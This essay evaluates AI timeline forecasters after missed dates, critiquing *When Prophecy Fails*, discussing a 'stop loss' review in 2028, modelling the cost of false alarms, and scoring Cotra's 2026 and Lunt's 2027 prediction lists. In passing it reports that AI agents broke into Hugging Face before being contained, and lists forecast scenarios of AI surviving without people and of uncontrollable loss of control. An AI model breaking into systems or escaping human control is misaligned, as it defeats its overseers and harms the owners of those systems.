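A missed date also affects the people who believed the forecast. The most famous study of this is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, had predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and their paid observers joined the group, posing as believers.

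In the psychologists' account, the group had hardly tried to win converts before the date. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world, and her followers eagerly took the news to the press. The psychologists concluded that people who have given up a lot for a belief may hold it more firmly after events disprove it, and may seek converts to reassure themselves. This became a founding example of the theory of cognitive dissonance. Applied to AI forecasters, the theory would predict that they promote their views more after their dates pass.

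Kelly (2025) compared the book with Festinger's recently unsealed papers and concluded in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* that the story is largely false. Martin's group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954 Charles Laughead, a doctor and leading follower, wrote to more than 50 editors and publishers. The book says that apparently none of them printed his announcement, but Kelly found it in a magazine from that September. The psychologists also classified similar events differently. They treated the hour or more that Martin spent explaining the prophecy to a cemetery-plot salesman who called in early December as part of a quiet period, but used the hour and a half she spent on an air force sergeant on 18 December to illustrate her recruiting.

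The researchers had also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers believed that Riecken had a special spiritual role, and he encouraged this belief. On the night the saucers failed to come, Riecken told Laughead that he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied with a speech about having too much at stake to doubt, which Riecken took as support for the theory. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the world being spared only after that. Kelly says that she later recanted and the group dissolved.

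Kelly's evidence about the months before the flood date is strong because much of it comes from the psychologists' own notes. Later studies also mostly failed to find what the psychologists had described. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group through a failed prediction found no surge of recruiting, and those who followed a Baha'i group found that it lost members and conviction. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed dates hurt recruitment. Some scholars of religion still hold that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study than groups that have vanished.

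A commenter in *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a forum thread about the paper, pointed out that if Kelly is right, the psychologists fit their own theory better than Martin did, because they made a prediction, saw it fail, and then campaigned successfully to spread it. But one more anecdote isn't enough to save the theory.

The book is not a sound basis for diagnosing AI forecasters who keep working after a missed date. The later studies suggest instead that a failed date may drive away a movement's own members. Even that finding applies only loosely to AI forecasters, because Martin's followers were certain the flood would come, while most AI forecasters give a probability.

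### A date for changing your mind

Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, asks people who worry about AI doom to decide in advance to pause and rethink their focus on it if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did in mid-2025. He calls this a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's instruction to sell a share once it falls to a set price.

Valentine accepts that AI is a real danger, but he suspects that some people project early emotional pain onto it, so that doom always seems to be getting closer and never arrives. He admits that this would be hard to disprove, and he supports it only with personal impressions. He also objects, more practically, that the community has spent about two decades trying to frighten people into action. He argues that fear may work when a house is on fire, but that over decades it exhausts people and tempts them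 to deceive and manipulate.

The first person to reply objected to the date. They said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that few expected anything terrible by 2028, so a quiet 2028 would match what most of them predicted. This objection has weakened since the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher back to 2027, because a review in January 2028 would now test a forecast that prominent people hold. The review would still provide little evidence about Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of takeover.

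Valentine's trigger is harder to defend because he describes it in two ways that can give opposite answers. Early in the post, the trigger is that the situation feels basically unchanged since 2025. Later, it is that there is more evidence of "increasing direness" than of actual doom. If AI keeps improving rapidly and nobody has died, the situation will have changed, so the first version means carrying on. The second means stopping, though a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against a risk that is expected to rise.

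A more useful trigger specifies the forecasts being compared, such as one person's 60% and another's 20% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. If none has arrived by the end of that year and nobody slowed development, readers should give more weight to the second person, and the first should acknowledge this publicly.

### When a warning is worth its cost

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who warns of a 10% risk should expect a false alarm 90% of the time, which is a worse ratio than the Weather Service's. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety alarms deliberately set the threshold very low to miss as few real emergencies as possible, even though most of the alarms then turn out to be false.

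Whether that is worthwhile depends on the costs. Let *p* be the chance of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *C* the cost of preventing it and *K* the harm a false alarm does by weakening later warnings. If people act on the warning and their action works, the warning is worth giving when

$$pL > C + (1-p)K, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C+K}{L+K}$$

In an invented case, prevention costs 1 and the disaster costs 50. If false alarms did no harm, any risk above 2% would justify a warning. But if a false alarm makes people 10 percentage points less likely to act on a later warning, and that warning has a 30% chance of being right about an equally bad disaster, then *K* is 0.1 × 0.3 × 50, or 1.5, and the threshold rises to about 5%. A 10% risk would still justify a warning unless a false alarm made people at least about 30 percentage points less likely to act on the later one.

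The case for silence is stronger when people probably won't act. With the same numbers, acting on a 10% warning gains 4 on average (5 in losses avoided, minus 1 for the burden of acting), while the expected damage to later warnings is 1.35 (0.9 × 1.5). If the chance that anyone will act is below about one in three, the warning does more harm than good. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a warning prevents a disaster and then looks like a false alarm. A forecaster who wants people to listen to later warnings therefore has a reason to ask for something they might do.

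Forecasters are also expected to change their minds. Kokotajlo moved his dates later and then earlier, and his critics would have a stronger complaint if he had ignored evidence in either direction. Readers can check for bias by tracking his probability for one fixed deadline, such as the end of 2030. If it rises with every revision, he has been reacting too slowly, because he could have predicted the next rise.

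Mowshowitz thinks "what matters is what happens next," not past failures of prediction. That is reasonable for somebody making plans. He says it is equally bad for a plan to assume that superintelligence won't come in 2027 and to have no fallback if it comes later. But most readers can't judge the technical evidence themselves, so they have to decide whom to believe, and a forecaster's past misses are some of the best information they have for doing that.

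### Six things to publish with a date

Much of the damage from a missed date comes from disputes over what the forecaster meant, which are easiest to prevent when the forecast is written. Two lists of predictions show what helps. Cotra published hers around the start of 2026, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. Lunt's list, from 2025, runs to the end of 2027.

1. **Name the event and who will decide.** Some of Cotra's tasks would be expensive to test, so she says she will go by the best judgement of friends who understand current AI. That is better than no judge, though a named outsider would be more convincing.
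2. **Give a distribution.** Three numbers are often enough, and Cotra usually gives a median with a 20th and an 80th percentile. Mark which inputs are guesses, and put the most likely outcome beside the frightening one. Cotra wrote that "most likely nothing too crazy is going to happen by the end of 2026".
3. **State the conditions.** Include the effects of the forecast itself. Valentine points out that if *AI 2027* fails, its supporters could say that its own publicity changed the outcome. They can only say so fairly if they named in advance the decisions that would count, such as a pause of a stated length.
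4. **Add early signs with dates.** Cotra gave a 5% chance to AI that beats the top human expert in every field by the end of 2026. The main route she saw began with the automation of AI research in about the middle of the year. Once the summer had passed without that, readers could lower the 5% without waiting for December.
5. **Say what would change your mind.** Lunt explains what others should learn if he is right, which is to be sceptical of fancy reasoning. He doesn't say what he would conclude about language models if he is wrong.
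6. **Schedule the review.** Cotra scored her 2025 forecasts before making new ones. She had been too high on most benchmarks and far too low on AI companies' revenue, at about $17 billion against $30.5 billion.

### Cotra's list for the end of 2026

Cotra's forecasts of measurable quantities start from these values:

| Measure | Value when she forecast | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
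|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 15 hours | 24 hours | Too long for METR to measure well, perhaps 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | None given | 169 | None given |
| Annualised December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
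| Optimists about AI minus pessimists | +4.4 points | −10 | +4 | +8 |

None of these forecasts can get a final grade before January, because they all depend on year-end results. If she is well calibrated, about 60% of the results, or two or three of the four, should fall between her 20th and 80th percentiles. METR's time horizon rose quickly at first, reaching 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

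In her revenue forecast, she mistakenly calls $110 billion roughly a fivefold increase. It is 3.6 times $30.5 billion, and a fivefold increase would give about $153 billion. A grader should use $110 billion because she gave that figure as her median.

She also listed ten tasks in pairs:

| Area | About 80% likely | About 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Playing video games | Play Pokémon, or something as hard, as well as a typical ten-year-old | Win at the new game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player |
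| Organising | Arrange a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Arrange a wedding for 100 guests |
| Video | Make a four-minute film with a fairly coherent plot from one paragraph | Make a film of over ten minutes that she can't easily tell from a festival entry |
| Designing games | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Make a ten-hour text adventure as good as one of her favourites, or a visual novel clearly better than another |
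| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Write a paper from scratch that a top journal or conference could publish |

AI has probably managed the harder mathematics task. If Christiano is roughly right about how much new mathematics AI produced in October, some of it must be good enough for a top journal. Cotra would then have underestimated AI's progress on this task, though she expected about one of her five "unlikely" tasks to happen. The Olympiad question is the easiest of the ten to settle, once people agree which problem was hardest. For the party, wedding and film tasks, somebody needs to run a test and judge the results.

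The number of correct forecasts helps test whether the forecaster was overconfident, and the number of tasks AI completed measures the pace of progress. If her ten forecasts were independent and each had an 80% chance of being right, she would get five or fewer right only about 3% of the time, so a score that low would suggest overconfidence. She expected AI to complete about five of the tasks. In a very fast year it could complete all ten, and she would then be right about the five easier tasks and wrong about the five harder ones.

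The four events she thought least likely can be scored provisionally. She gave 10% to the near-full automation of AI research, 5% to AI better than the top expert in every field, 2.5% to AI that could survive and grow without people, and 0.5% to a loss of control that even the US military couldn't reverse. None seems to have happened by December. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting them, and people contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If nothing changes before the year ends, her average Brier score on these four will be about 0.003, which is excellent but means little for events this unlikely.

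### Lunt's list for the end of 2027

Lunt expects language models to plateau because he thinks they are good at "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic, but not at "deep" thinking. He says deep thinking happens when the unconscious mind makes useful new connections, as in a clever joke or a scientific idea. He blames the models' design. They pass information through a fixed number of layers and, in his account, lose their working memory each time they produce a word. This overstates the problem, because a model can consult stored intermediate results from earlier words. He admits that his case rests on intuition from using AI on real programming problems.

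He gives no probabilities, so nobody will be able to measure his calibration. Some of his predictions are still checkable, and events have already tested a few:

| Lunt's prediction for the end of 2027 | Difficulty in judging it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing particularly scary happens, beyond the hype of 2025 | "Scary" has no test | Doubtful since the Hugging Face break-in |
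| AI is not meaningfully improving itself | "Meaningfully" has no threshold | Doubtful if METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration |
| People broadly accept that language models are plateauing | He doesn't say which people | Looks wrong so far, with a year to go |
| AI makes no important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident | "Except by accident" could excuse almost anything | Doubtful if mathematics counts |
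| AI can't make a game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027 | Somebody must judge quality | Open |
| AI can beat a wide variety of video games it hasn't played before | Needs a list of games | Open |
| The market for AI companions at least doubles | Needs a source for its size | Open |
| He can't buy a car that drives well enough for him not to have to | Depends on sales as well as ability | Open |

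A reader pointed out a problem with the car prediction. Waymo already runs self-driving cars but hires them out instead of selling them, so Lunt could be right about what he can buy but wrong about what AI can do. His video-game prediction is more optimistic than the rest of his list and close to what Ege Erdil expects, so it would count in favour of both men if it came true.

Lunt also predicts that AI won't substantially speed up software projects, and he puts the gain in his own productivity at under 25%. Here is how he could have published that claim, with an invented probability:

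- Event: by 31 December 2027, no randomised trial with at least 100 professional programmers shows AI cutting the time they need for real projects by more than 25%.
- Judge: a named researcher who sells neither AI nor advice about it.
- Probability: 70%.
- Condition: void unless somebody publishes at least one trial of that size using models released in 2027.
- Early sign: the first such trial published by July 2027 shows a saving below 15%.
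- Change of mind: if two trials show savings above 40%, he will stop expecting language models to plateau soon.
- Review: 15 January 2028, on the same page as the forecast.
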